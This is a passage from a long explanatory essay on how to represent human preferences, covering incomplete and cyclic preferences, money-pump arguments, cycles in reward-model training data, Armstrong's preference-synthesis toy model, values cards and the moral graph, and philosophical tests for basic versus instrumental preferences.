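Both functions score the better-paid law job above the ordinary one, so she prefers it. They rank law and music in opposite orders, even after the raise, when music scores 6 to law's 4 on one function and 3 to law's 7 on the other. No single function can rank law with a raise above ordinary law while leaving both unranked against music. If we averaged the two functions, for example, law and music would tie at 4.5 and law with a raise would score 5.5, so the raise would make her prefer law to music.

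The rule also covers lotteries. A coin flip between law and music has an expected utility of 4.5 on both functions. If teaching scores 5 on both, Alice can't rank it against either law or music, but she prefers it to the coin flip.

Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a counterpart to von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory for people with gaps. He thought completeness perhaps the most questionable of their axioms, even as an ideal. In his theory, a single function can agree with every preference a person has, but it also puts her unranked pairs in some order, so nobody could recover the gaps from it. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok filled this hole in 2004. They dropped completeness, kept the other axioms and slightly strengthened continuity, and proved that preferences over lotteries satisfy these conditions if and only if there is a set *U*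 of functions such that

L ≽ M exactly when Σ *p*ₖ *u*(Oₖ) ≥ Σ *q*ₖ *u*(Oₖ) for every *u* in *U*.

The mathematics needs more care when there are infinitely many outcomes. Aumann (1964), in a correction to *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, reported that one of his theorems was false as stated, though true when a finite number of functions defines the preferences. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (2021) shows that a standard continuity condition guarantees a set of functions that defines the preferences when the space of lotteries has countably many dimensions, but not when it has uncountably many.

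Gaps in preferences may also explain some behaviour that looks irrational. A patient who accepts an operation when told how many people survive it, but refuses when told how many die, seems to reverse her preference. But Sher and McKenzie (2022), in *Incomplete preferences and rational framing effects*, point out that requiring the same answer under both descriptions assumes her preferences are complete. If she had no ranking to begin with, the wording filled a gap rather than reversing a preference.

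### Can anyone exploit the gaps?

Defenders of completeness reply that people with gaps in their preferences can lose money. A money pump is a series of offers that leads someone to pay for what she could have kept for free. *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, describes one for people with gaps. Suppose Alice holds the ordinary law job and somebody offers to swap it for music. She has no preference between them, so she may accept. The same person then offers to swap music for a law job with slightly lower pay, which scores 2 and 5. Again she has no preference, so she may accept. If she accepts both offers, she ends up with a job that scores lower on both functions than the one she started with.

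She doesn't have to accept, so this doesn't reliably exploit her. She might stop at music, which she doesn't rank below her old job. Gustafsson argues that accepting the first swap is still irrational. He thinks only the jobs she can still get should matter when she decides on the second swap, and she doesn't rank the poorly paid law job below music. So if the two swaps together are a mistake, the first must be the mistake. Whether it was a mistake can't depend on what she does later, so she should refuse it even if she is sure she would stop at music. His full argument for completeness uses this rule of precaution as a premise.

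The philosopher Elliott Thornley replies in *There are no coherence theorems* that the argument assumes only the options still open to a person should guide her choice, which is probably false. Alice could instead refuse anything worse than an option she has already turned down. She could then swap law for music and reject the poorly paid law job, so nobody could exploit her, even though she still has no ranking of law and music.

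Under this rule, two people with the same music contract and the same offer may choose differently because one of them gave up a law job for the contract. Gustafsson considers the lost job a sunk cost. But people remember what they gave up, and it's hard to see what Alice loses by doing so. Some readers of Thornley's essay objected that the rule gradually completes her preferences, since each refusal rules out further options. Even if it does, her final ranking depends on the order of the offers, so it doesn't show that she had a complete ranking beforehand.

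### Rankings that run in a circle

The money pump for cyclic preferences is older and simpler. In Gustafsson's example, an academic in 1955 prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, because the post has more prestige and the pay is only a little lower. She prefers the associate post to an assistant professorship at $6,000 for the same reason. But she prefers the assistant post to the full professorship, because it pays a lot more. A dean who charges her $20 for each swap to a post she prefers can move her through all three and back to where she started, $60 poorer, as often as he likes.

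She could stop him by thinking ahead, but he can change the offers. He tells her she can pay $20 now and keep the full professorship for good. If she refuses, he will offer her the associate post instead, and if she refuses that too, the assistant post. If she refuses all three, she keeps the full professorship for free. She works backwards. At the last offer she would take the assistant post, so the second offer is really a choice between the associate post and the assistant post, and she would take the associate post. Her first choice is therefore between the full professorship less $20 and the associate post, and she pays. The argument assumes she would always give up some sum, however small, to get what she prefers.

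This is at best a reason not to have intransitive preferences. Amos Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969) tested whether people have them. His five gambles offered prizes from $5.00 down to $4.00 in steps of 25 cents, with chances of winning that rose from 7/24 to 11/24. He showed the prizes as numbers and the chances as sectors of a disc, so neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to win. Tversky expected people to choose the larger prize between neighbours, but the better chance between the two extremes. He screened 18 Harvard students, picked eight who showed signs of this intransitive pattern, and had them choose between every pair 20 times. Most of the eight chose as he expected.

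People don't give the same answer all 20 times, so Tversky counted the option a person chose more than half the time as the one she preferred. Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober objected in 2011 that these majority choices can form a cycle even when the person's preferences never do. Suppose a person's ranking of three gambles varies with her mood. From best to worst, she ranks them *x*, *y*, *z* on a third of occasions, *y*, *z*, *x* on another third, and *z*, *x*, *y* on the rest. She then chooses *x* over *y* two-thirds of the time, and does the same for *y* over *z* and *z* over *x*, although her ranking is transitive on every occasion.

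Such a mixture of rankings still has testable consequences. For any three options, the probabilities must satisfy

P(*x* over *y*) + P(*y* over *z*) − P(*x* over *z*) ≤ 1.

The moody gambler just meets this condition, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. Someone who chose *x* over *y* 90 per cent of the time, *y* over *z* 90 per cent of the time, and *x* over *z* 10 per cent of the time would score 1.7 and fail. Regenwetter and colleagues applied tests of this kind to Tversky's data and to more than 20 other studies, and found that mixtures of transitive rankings could explain much of the supposed evidence for cycles. They also repeated his experiment with 18 people and found very few violations.

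Michael Birnbaum objected that their test treats a person's 20 answers as independent draws from an unchanging mixture of rankings, although people may change their minds gradually or remember earlier answers. Experiments so far suggest that stable cycles are rare in choices between simple gambles, but also that one fixed ranking describes many people poorly.

Indifference need not be transitive. In a row of a thousand cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the one before, nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups. A person may therefore be indifferent between the two cups in every neighbouring pair and yet clearly prefer the first cup to the last.

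### Circles in the data that train language models

A reward model that gives each text a single number can't represent a cycle, but the comparisons developers fit it to can contain cycles. The teaching notes *Preferences and How to Learn Them* give three reasons real data violate the axioms: people make mistakes, their preferences may not satisfy the axioms, and different people prefer different things.

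Pooled preferences can form a cycle even when no individual's preferences do. Suppose one reader ranks three poems 1, 2, 3 from best to worst, a second ranks them 2, 3, 1, and a third ranks them 3, 1, 2. Two of the three prefer poem 1 to poem 2, two prefer 2 to 3, and two prefer 3 to 1. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in the eighteenth century. A cycle in pooled comparisons is therefore weak evidence that any individual's preferences are cyclic. Finding a cycle in one person's preferences requires her choices on all three pairs, but many training sets contain only two answers to each request, which make only one pair.

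Kaizhao Liu and colleagues proved in 2025 that a reward model can fully represent pooled preferences only if those preferences contain no Condorcet cycle. They also proved that, under a probabilistic model of readers' preferences, cycles become almost certain as the number of possible answers grows. The second result follows from the model's assumptions, not from counting cycles in actual data. Readers who all prefer correct answers to wrong ones will produce fewer cycles than readers who rank answers at random.

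Even without a cycle, pooling can produce a number that is hard to interpret. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the data, such as the reader's identity or the criterion they used. They prove that standard preference learning combines these contexts by a voting rule called the Borda count, which adds up how many rivals an option beats on each voter's list. Suppose three readers rank answers A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. A gets 3 × 2 = 6 points, B gets 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7, and C gets 2. B wins, although three of the five readers prefer A to B.

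Some newer models can represent cycles. In 2024 Yifan Zhang and colleagues proposed a general preference model that gives each answer a list of numbers and scores answers in pairs. In the simplest case, answer *i* has two numbers (*a*ᵢ, *b*ᵢ), and its score against answer *j* is *a*ᵢ*b*ⱼ − *b*ᵢ*a*ⱼ, which changes sign when *i* and *j* are swapped. If poem 1 has (1, 0), poem 2 has (0, 1) and poem 3 has (−1, −1), then poem 1 beats poem 2, poem 2 beats poem 3 and poem 3 beats poem 1, each by 1.

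A system trained on such a model has no single best answer to aim for. In 2023, Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed training it towards a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats on average. Here, the system would pick each poem a third of the time. That might be reasonable if a single reader's preferences formed the cycle. If the cycle comes from combining three readers with different tastes, it would be better to find out which of them is asking.

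### Things that money can't make up for

Some people hold that no amount of one good makes up for losing another. The philosopher James Griffin called it "trumping" when any amount of A, however small, is worth more than any amount of B. In a weaker version, only a large enough amount of A outranks any amount of B. Trumping is also known as lexical priority, because it ranks options the way a dictionary orders words, comparing second letters only when the first letters match.

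Preferences can be complete and transitive and still not fit on one scale. Suppose Alice always puts her child's safety before money. She prefers "safe, and £10 richer" to "safe", and "safe" to "harmed". Von Neumann and Morgenstern's Continuity axiom requires some probability *p* at which she finds "safe" exactly as good as a gamble that gives "safe, and £10 richer" with probability *p* and "harmed" otherwise. But she prefers "safe" to any gamble with a risk of harm, and if *p* is 1, she prefers the gamble to "safe". So there is no such *p*.

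If safety and money both vary continuously, no utility function can represent Alice's preferences, even without lotteries. Each level of safety would need its own interval of numbers, running from the function's value when Alice is poorer to its value when she is richer. These intervals can't overlap, so each would contain a fraction that no other interval contains, but there are only countably many fractions and uncountably many levels of safety. Two functions can represent her preferences if the second only breaks ties in the first. Unlike the set of functions for the two careers, they rank every pair of options. Gustafsson finds compelling money pumps against violations of completeness, transitivity and independence, but only something close to a money pump against violations of continuity.

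Few people seem to live by strict, or lexical, priorities, since parents who say that nothing matters more than their child's safety still drive the child to the shops. But people do refuse to trade some things openly, and psychologists call the values involved "sacred". In experiments published in 2007, Jeremy Ginges and colleagues presented Israelis and Palestinians with peace deals that required compromise over issues they held sacred. Adding money to the deal increased violent opposition to it, while a symbolic concession by the other side reduced it. Lexical priority would at most make the money irrelevant, so it doesn't explain why the offer did harm. A function that adds the value of the money to the value of the deal wrongly implies that the offer would make the deal more attractive. The participants apparently saw a deal with a payment as a different and more insulting thing.

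### One function made from many partial preferences

In 2019 Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published a research agenda that assumes human preferences are contradictory, changeable and incomplete. He proposed building a single utility function from them anyway, mainly because an AI system that can modify itself seems more likely to keep a utility function than a looser set of goals. A utility function is also easier to transfer from one agent to another.

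The method starts from partial preferences, such as "I wish I were rich". Each one compares two situations in a person's own mental model of the world that differ only along one dimension, and is weighted by how strongly the person holds it. The AI collects these preferences by asking brief hypothetical questions, chosen to disturb the person's thinking as little as possible, and works out what the person's concepts refer to in the world. It then generalises similar preferences to cover all situations and combines them according to their weights, which it adjusts to reflect the person's preferences about their own preferences.

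Armstrong wanted this procedure to be adequate rather than elegant, meaning it shouldn't lead to disaster or ignore anything the person strongly values. In *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, he considers someone who likes bacon and wants to stay slim. The AI weights both wishes and looks for the best compromise. He then adds liposuction, an option she has never thought about. She would oppose it after a description beginning "lazy people can cheat by..." and approve after one beginning "efficient people can optimise by...". Armstrong suggests averaging the views she would reach in futures where she thinks about the question without undue influence from the AI. He admits he hasn't solved the critical problem of defining those futures.

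His *Full toy model for preference learning* works through the procedure for a robot that sorts blue eggs ("bleggs") and red cubes ("rubes") into bins. The robot prefers a rube in the rube bin to one in the blegg bin, with weight 20. It also prefers a rube in the rube bin to one on the floor, and one on the floor to one in the blegg bin, each with weight 12. These weights don't quite fit on a single scale, because the two smaller preferences add up to 24, not 20.

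Adding up the preferences would be the obvious way to combine them, but *Toy model piece #5* explains why it fails. Suppose A beats B and C, and B beats C, D and E, all with equal weight. If each win adds a point and each loss takes one away, A and B both score 2, although the only direct comparison puts A above B. Armstrong instead treats each preference rather like a spring that tries to hold two outcomes apart by a distance equal to its weight. He chooses the utilities that strain the springs least, and heavier preferences count for more. With the floor at 0, the rube bin at *x* and the blegg bin at −*x*, the strain is

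20 × (20 − 2*x*)² + 12 × (12 − *x*)² + 12 × (12 − *x*)².

It is smallest when *x* is about 10.46, between the 10 that the direct comparison of the bins implies and the 12 that the comparisons with the floor imply. The corresponding weights for bleggs are 17, 9 and 9, which give 8.60.

A conveyor belt also carries objects out of the room. The robot dislikes any object moving a step along it (weight 1) and prefers a rube on the floor to a rube on the belt (weight 2). It has no preference between a blegg on the floor and a blegg on the belt. Nothing then connects "blegg on the belt" with "blegg elsewhere", so Armstrong gives both groups the same average utility. A blegg at the start of the belt therefore scores +2, higher than a blegg on the floor. Armstrong concedes that common sense would have the values run from 0 down to −4.

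The robot also has preferences about its preferences. It wants to treat rubes and bleggs alike (weight 1). This moves each of the bin weights one step closer together, to 19, 11 and 11 for rubes and 18, 10 and 10 for bleggs, and solving again gives about 9.84 and 9.22. It also wants only the bins to matter (weight 2), which cancels the belt preferences. Finally, it wants answers that vary with the question's phrasing to count for less. Reducing each weight by the spread of the robot's answers gives 9 and 8.40, and the final function mixes this result with the previous one.

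A commenter on *Toy model piece #5* asked why unconnected groups should have the same average. Another reader, discussing an earlier version, imagined someone who ranks comfortable lives by how much company they offer, and lives in extreme poverty by how good the safety net is. Equal averages would rate the lives in poverty as highly, on average, as the comfortable ones. Armstrong answered that a further preference, for comfort over poverty, would connect the two groups, but this works only if someone thinks to ask about that preference.

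A third reader showed that the same version gives results that depend on how finely one divides the world. Suppose four worlds are ranked A < B < C < D and three others X < Y < Z, with equal steps and equal averages. D scores 3 and Z scores 2. If X is split into three versions that differ in the position of one atom, and the person has a faint preference among them, Z rises to 4, above D. Armstrong replied that such faint preferences belong in a separate group with a very low weight. The spring method would give them little force, but if it still counts each version of X as a world when it equalises the averages, splitting X raises Z's score.

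*Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9* criticises the plan as a whole, comparing it with early image recognition, where researchers who designed features by hand later lost out to large models with few hand-made parts. It also suggests that the hardest work may be finding people's partial preferences and the mental models behind them, which the toy model takes for granted. And it doubts that people's views about how to combine their preferences are reliable, since people often recommend principles that would be disastrous if an AI followed them. A comment on the full toy model adds that people struggle to use a consistent scale across very large and very small values and don't notice this, so a system that learns only from their answers will copy the distortion.

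Armstrong describes the finished function as a construction that involves some arbitrary choices, and doesn't claim it was in the person's head all along. He expects most people to answer "no!" when an AI tells them what they really prefer. A set of functions would require fewer of these choices, because it could leave the blegg on the belt unranked against the blegg on the floor. Whether an AI could safely leave such options unranked depends partly on whether Gustafsson or Thornley is right, since a system that loses nothing by doing so has less reason to rank them.

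## Would a description in words capture more than a formula?

Armstrong's finished function, like Alice's ranking of vegetables over ice cream, leaves out the reasons behind the preferences. Suppose Alice has to turn down a job applicant, and she picks the second of two letters her assistant drafts. She may have found the first one cruel, or she may have wanted a shorter letter. If she needs a note next week to a colleague whose mother has died, the assistant would write it better if it knew why she picked the second letter.

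In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton call "preference" a thin concept, because it marks one option as better without describing either. Thick concepts such as "cruel", "honest" or "funny" describe and evaluate at once. Calling a letter cruel describes how it treats the reader and also condemns it. People construct their preferences from judgements like these, so a ranking records the resulting preferences but not the judgements behind them.

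A defender of formulas can reply that a utility function could include kindness as one of the quantities it adds up. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that kindness, honesty and brevity may not fit on a single scale. They also point out that judging kindness is not like measuring length. To judge whether an action was helpful, for example, you have to work out what the other person was trying to do and whether the action brought them closer to it. That makes such concepts hard to compute, but a formula can use the result once somebody has computed them.

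Zhi-Xuan and colleagues model a decision in three stages, called evaluate, commensurate and decide. Alice rates the drafts separately on kindness, honesty and brevity. She then weighs these ratings against each other as far as she can, perhaps differently for an applicant than for a friend, and may leave some drafts unranked. Finally, she acts on whatever ranking she has. An observer could recover her reasons by working backwards through this process from her choices, but the choices alone may not contain enough information. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that language models could supply some of the missing information, since the models have learned how people use words like "cruel". They also propose that an AI assistant should aim to meet the standards of a good assistant, negotiated by the people affected, rather than simply satisfy its user's preferences. This is a research agenda,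 and they ran no experiments on it.

Research on aligning AI with human values commonly uses preferences as a stand-in for those values. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on the subject and found that 82 per cent did this. They also found that 79 per cent neither defined nor described values, 91 per cent didn't specify whose values they meant, and only 9 per cent treated values as principles.

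The sample probably exaggerates the reliance on preferences, because Smart and colleagues drew it from papers that cite at least one of four influential works that helped establish the practice of training models on human comparisons. The two annotators who read each paper agreed 86 per cent of the time on whether it used preferences or principles, and 75 per cent on whether it defined values. They agreed only 53 per cent of the time on whether its account of values was thin or thick, although they had written the definitions themselves.

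### Principles recovered from choices

One way to restore the reasons is to write them down as principles. In a method called Constitutional AI, developers write a short list of principles in ordinary language, known as a constitution, and a language model uses it to judge which of two texts is better. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) works in the other direction, starting from a set of human choices between pairs of texts and looking for the short list of principles that best lets a model reproduce them.

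A language model first proposes principles that would explain each choice in a sample of pairs. The program then groups similar principles, keeps one from each group, tests these on the data and discards the poor ones. The remaining list, called a constitution, is scored by the percentage of the original choices that a model reproduces when following it. The proposed principles can be too narrow to be useful. *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment* (2025) gives the example of one that favours the response engaging with the user's interest in Sahawiq, a hot sauce.

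In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026), Clifford, Amir and colleagues tested the method on three existing preference datasets with six language models. Models following the extracted principles reproduced 64.5 per cent of choices they had not seen, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A refined version, which rewrites weak principles using cases where they fail, reached 65.5 per cent. Nobody asked the people who made the choices whether the principles matched their reasons.

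Clifford and colleagues also applied the same list in two ways. Either a model read the whole list and gave a verdict, or they counted each principle's verdict as one vote and the majority won. The two procedures agreed on only 73 per cent of pairs, or 78 per cent with the refined principles. A list that favours both kindness and honesty doesn't settle which letter is better when the kinder one is less honest, so a model has to decide, and it may rely on its own preferences. Clifford and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should evaluate a constitution and whatever applies it as one system.

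### Values cards and the moral graph

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman tried to get more specific descriptions by interviewing people. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), they take from the philosopher Charles Taylor a definition of values as "criteria, used in choice, which are not merely instrumental". If you are choosing a restaurant in which to reconnect with a dear friend, you want one that is open and that allows intimacy. Only intimacy counts as a value here, because it is something you want to cherish, while opening hours matter only as a means to having dinner.

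Their interviewer was a chatbot running on GPT-4. Each participant chose one of three questions that somebody might put to an AI system, such as a Christian girl's request for advice about an abortion, and said what the system should consider in answering. If a participant replied with a slogan, the chatbot asked what good thing the slogan protected, or asked about a time when the participant had lived by it and what they had paid attention to. It was also instructed to check that each criterion mattered for its own sake. It then wrote a "values card" with a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to, and the participant could edit the card.

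The format is meant to separate values that share a name. For example, three of the published cards could all be called honesty. One is about matching statements to the strength of the evidence, another about phrasing things so that the listener doesn't misunderstand, and the third about speaking in a way that feels true to oneself. Alice's assistant would write a different rejection letter depending on which card it followed.

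To combine the cards, GPT-4 wrote short stories about people who moved from one value to another, and participants said whether the person in each story had become wiser. When most said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second for that kind of situation. The resulting network is the moral graph. PageRank, an algorithm for ranking web pages, then finds the values with the most support by passing votes along the arrows. If some people think B is wiser than A, and others think C is wiser than B, the votes for B also raise C's score.

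The trial involved 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and politics, and produced 85 values and 100 arrows with only one small cycle. Ninety-seven per cent of participants arrived at a card, 89 per cent felt well represented, and 89 per cent thought their value had ended up in a fair place on the graph. Comparable samples who wrote and voted on statements online rated that process lower.

These figures show that people liked the process, but they are weaker evidence that the cards were accurate, because people may accept a flattering description of themselves. Participants were about as willing to apply cards written for other questions (38.3 per cent) as cards written for their own (38.2 per cent). Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign that the cards generalise, but it would also happen if the cards were too bland to fit one question better than another. The researchers acknowledge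 that GPT-4's stories could have swayed the votes. They hadn't yet trained a model on the graph. Their evidence that cards give clear guidance is a sample conversation, and they didn't measure whether two readers of a card would choose the same reply.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), by Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and many others, generalises the idea and criticises both preference rankings and plain text. Its example for plain text is a system told to "be helpful" that is asked for the answers to a student's take-home exam. The system could give the answers, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the concepts, and the instruction doesn't settle which. The paper calls for "thick models of value", which restrict what may count as a value without saying which values are right, much as a grammar restricts what counts as a sentence.

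They describe four ways a model can restrict what counts as a value. It can require values to have a certain subject or format, as the values cards do. It can require a link to real practice, so that a norm counts only if some community follows it. It can keep only considerations that stay beneficial from many people's standpoints, as honesty tends to. Or it can require a new value to improve on an old one, for instance by correcting an omission. One of their arguments also applies to anyone who wants to end up with a formula. You could ask a person to make endlessly many comparisons, and to find out whether she values integrity, you have to ask about particular trade-offs, such as keeping a promise under pressure. Choosing those questions already takes a concept of integrity.

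Edelman and colleagues report no new trial, and in comparing the three approaches they describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations. The main worked example is the moral graph, so the direct evidence from people still comes from those 500 Americans.

### What "precise" should require

There is good reason to distrust a description in words, because people often act differently from how they say they would, which Li discusses as the attitude–behaviour gap. Alice might sincerely tell an interviewer that kindness comes first and still send the short letter whenever she is busy. Her choices don't perfectly reflect her values either, since time pressure may have determined them.

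A description in words also has to be interpreted. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes how an American judge, Kevin Newsom, used ChatGPT to test the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". The word can mean changing how land looks, maintaining what grows there, or altering the environment more broadly. A model that gives only one reading hides the others. If Alice's assistant interprets "kind" as "gentle", that interpretation becomes part of her description although she never chose it.

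Clifford and colleagues measured how much the reading of a principle depends on which model reads it. When two different models both judged that a principle applied to a pair of texts, they agreed about 73 per cent of the time on which text it favoured. A single model asked twice gave the same answer 81 per cent of the time, so most of the disagreement between models would have arisen with one model alone. All six models were small or old by the standards of late 2026, and stronger ones may read principles more consistently.

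A formula avoids part of this problem, since anyone who puts the same numbers into a utility function gets the same answer. But if one of the inputs is the kindness of a letter, somebody has to rate the letter, and "kind" is still ambiguous. It seems better to ask whether different interpreters of any description, in words or symbols, would reach the same verdicts.

Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, turned this question into a score for written rules. Readers get a rule and a set of concrete cases, and say whether the rule permits each case and whether it prohibits it. If *x* is the average share of "permitted" verdicts on a case, the ambiguity for that case is

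4 × *x* × (1 − *x*),

and the rule's score is the average over all the cases. With 30 readers who all agree, a case scores 0. If 27 say "permitted" and 3 say "prohibited", it scores 4 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.36, and an even split scores 1. A case also scores 1 if every reader is completely unsure.

Dong and colleagues tested 20 rules about speech on university campuses against 20 real controversies. Thirty American adults, balanced between Republicans, Democrats and independents, judged each rule. Each person judged two rules, so the study needed about 300 people. The researchers also had a language model play 30 different readers. Its ranking of the rules by ambiguity had a correlation of 0.48 with the human ranking, where 1 would be a perfect match. Asking a model directly how ambiguous each rule was worked much worse. In a set built to include rules that sound decisive but divide readers, the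 direct ratings put the rules in nearly the reverse of the order given by disagreement between simulated readers. To find out whether a description is precise, one therefore has to try it on cases.

Lawyers have long experience of getting different readers to agree on what a text means. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists some of their methods, including a fixed order of priority between laws and the duty to follow earlier rulings. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) recommends supplementing written principles with human decisions about varied cases. Alice could add such decisions to her written description by marking ten old letters as kind enough or too harsh.

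Agreement between readers isn't enough. Readers applying the description "Alice prefers the shorter letter" would nearly always reach the same verdict, but it would be a bad description if what she minded was cruelty. A description also has to match her own verdicts on letters that weren't used to write it. The values-card trial didn't measure agreement or this match, while Clifford and colleagues measured both, but for principles drawn from many people's choices at once.

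### Preferences that change in the telling

Both tests assume that Alice already has verdicts before anyone asks for them. Kanwal and Tran dispute this in *Constructive Alignment* (2026). Drawing on psychology and economics, they argue that people form many of their preferences through interaction, including being asked about them. People express different preferences depending on whether they choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. After a choice, people often like the option they picked more than they did before and the one they rejected less, particularly when they had no strong preference to begin with. Many people plan to wait for the larger of two rewards while both are far off, then take the smaller one when it is within reach.

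If so, eliciting a preference can change it. The values-card participants said they understood better what was important to them afterward. The interview may have helped them notice values they already had, or they may have settled on some as GPT-4 suggested the words. We can't tell which happened from the trial, because it recorded their values only through the chatbot.

Any fixed description, whether in words or a formula, therefore captures a person's preferences only at one time, though economists do have models in which utility depends on a person's current state, such as hunger. Some parts of a description should stay accurate longer than others. Kanwal and Tran distinguish immediate wants, practical goals, commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values. They cite research suggesting that people often keep a goal while changing the actions that serve it, and that abstract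 values are relatively persistent. "Alice wants to treat people decently when she disappoints them" may still be true in ten years, long after her choice between two drafts has stopped mattering. But that sentence leaves more for the assistant to interpret than her choice does.

Kanwal and Tran conclude that designers should govern how AI systems influence people's preferences over time, so that the changes are ones people endorse on reflection and don't result from manipulation. They offer a framework but no experiment. The framework has difficulty with a case like this: Alice's assistant writes gentle letters for her for a year, and she comes to find her old ones harsh. She may well endorse the change, but she would be judging it by standards that partly came from the assistant. If she were asked beforehand, she would be judging without having seen what the gentler letters are like.

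## What makes a preference basic rather than instrumental?

Alice's choice between two draft letters mattered only as a way of treating someone decently. For a description of her to stay accurate after that choice is forgotten, it has to separate her basic preferences from her instrumental ones. Philosophers have worked on this distinction since Plato, but mostly to find out what is good, not what a particular person wants. The two can differ, since a miser can want money for its own sake even if money isn't good for its own sake. Still, most of the philosophers' tests also work for preferences.

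### Asking why until the answers stop

In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume imagined asking a man why he exercises. The man answers that he wants to keep his health. If you ask why he wants health, he says that sickness is painful. If you ask why he hates pain, he has no answer, because he doesn't hate it for the sake of anything else. He might instead say that he needs health for his work, work for money and money for pleasure, but he can't give a further reason for wanting pleasure. Hume concluded that one thing can't always be the reason for wanting another, and that "something must be desirable on its own account".

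When a person holds each preference in a chain for the sake of the next, every preference but the last depends on a belief that satisfying it will help satisfy the next. If a man who exercises for his health learns that exercise does nothing for it, he loses his reason to exercise but keeps his reason to want health.

People explaining why something is good can stop at different answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) uses the example of why it is good to help people in need. One person might say that it just is good for people's needs to be met. Another might say that meeting their needs pleases them, and that pleasure just is good. Both would give the same help today, but only the second has a reason to switch to some other way of pleasing people.

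Both of Hume's chains end in feelings, but later in the same book he rejected psychological hedonism, the view that people ultimately want only pleasure and the absence of pain. He argued that a man without vanity takes no delight in praise, so a person must want fame before fame can please him. In the same way, hunger makes us seek food, and the pleasure of eating comes from satisfying the hunger. We can then want that pleasure too, as when someone skips lunch to enjoy dinner more. So a man who says he wants fame because it would please him may have the order backwards.

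A person may also be wrong about why she prefers something. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences, some researchers think that people often settle on an overall preference first and find reasons for it afterwards. Food preferences, for example, seem to come partly from habit. Hume's man may exercise because he always has, and say he does it for his health because that sounds sensible.

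### Taking the consequences away

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), a preference is basic if the person wants the thing at least partly for its own sake. Its example is a father who wants his child to do well for the child's sake, and also because he would lose sleep if the child did badly. His preference is both basic and instrumental. The definition doesn't help an observer who can't tell which of these two motives the father has.

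A more usable test is whether someone would keep the preference after learning that its object leads to nothing else they want. Schwarz's *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of someone who wants a hammer to hang up a picture. If she learns that the hammer won't help, and she has no other use for it, she should stop wanting it, though she will probably still want the picture on the wall.

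The test can fail in both directions. Someone who took up running for her heart may keep running from habit after her doctor tells her it makes no difference, although she has no wish to run for its own sake. A basic preference can also depend on a belief. Suppose a woman supports a football team because she believes her late grandfather did. She wants the team to win and doesn't expect anything to follow from it, but she may lose interest if she learns that he supported a different team.

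The British philosopher G. E. Moore asked which things we would judge good if they existed "in absolute isolation". He used this test to argue against hedonism. If only pleasure were good, a world containing nothing but pleasure would be better than one with slightly less pleasure but also knowledge, love and beauty, and he found that absurd. To apply the test to Alice's preferences, we can ask whether she would still want something if she got it and nothing else changed. The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm later offered a version closer to this question about Alice, concerning the attitude that would be fitting towards a state of affairs if one considered it without regard to its circumstances or consequences.

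Considering a thing in isolation works well for pain, which would be bad in any surroundings, but badly for things whose appeal lies in their relation to something else. A collector may want the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation without hoping to gain anything by it, but apart from its history it is an ordinary pen.

### Ends that owe their value to something else

Cases like the pen led Korsgaard (2012) to argue, in *Two distinctions in goodness* (first published in 1983), that philosophers had treated two questions as one. The first is whether we value a thing as an end or as a means. The second is whether its value comes from the thing itself or from its relations to other things. We can value Lincoln's pen as an end even though its value comes from its past.

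In *A Distinction in Value* (1999), Wlodek Rabinowicz and Toni Rønnow-Rasmussen make the same claim by saying that some final values (values things have as ends) are not intrinsic, meaning that they don't depend on the thing's internal properties. One of their examples is a dress that belonged to Princess Diana, which an admirer may treasure only because it was hers, with no use for it in mind.

Because the admirer values the dress for its history, an exact copy is worth little to her, though it would do just as well if she valued the dress for its internal properties. She would take the real dress even if it had faded. A helper trying to satisfy her couldn't predict these choices from knowing only that the dress is an end for her.

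Korsgaard also described ends that depend on being useful, such as a mink coat or a beautifully enamelled frying pan. People who want a mink coat won't swap it for a plastic parka, even a warmer one, so they can't want it only for warmth. Yet they might not care for it if nobody could wear it. Someone who applied the survival test to the pan would probably find that its owner loses interest once it can no longer cook, and would wrongly conclude that she wanted it only for cooking.

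Not everyone accepts that an object such as a pen Lincoln used can really be an end. A critic can say that the collector wants, for its own sake, the state of affairs in which he owns the pen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intrinsic value leaves the question open, because the answer depends on what sort of thing can be valuable for its own sake. The critic's version is convenient for describing preferences because formal languages already compare states of affairs, but the list of outcomes must then include who owned what.

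### Wanting an instance

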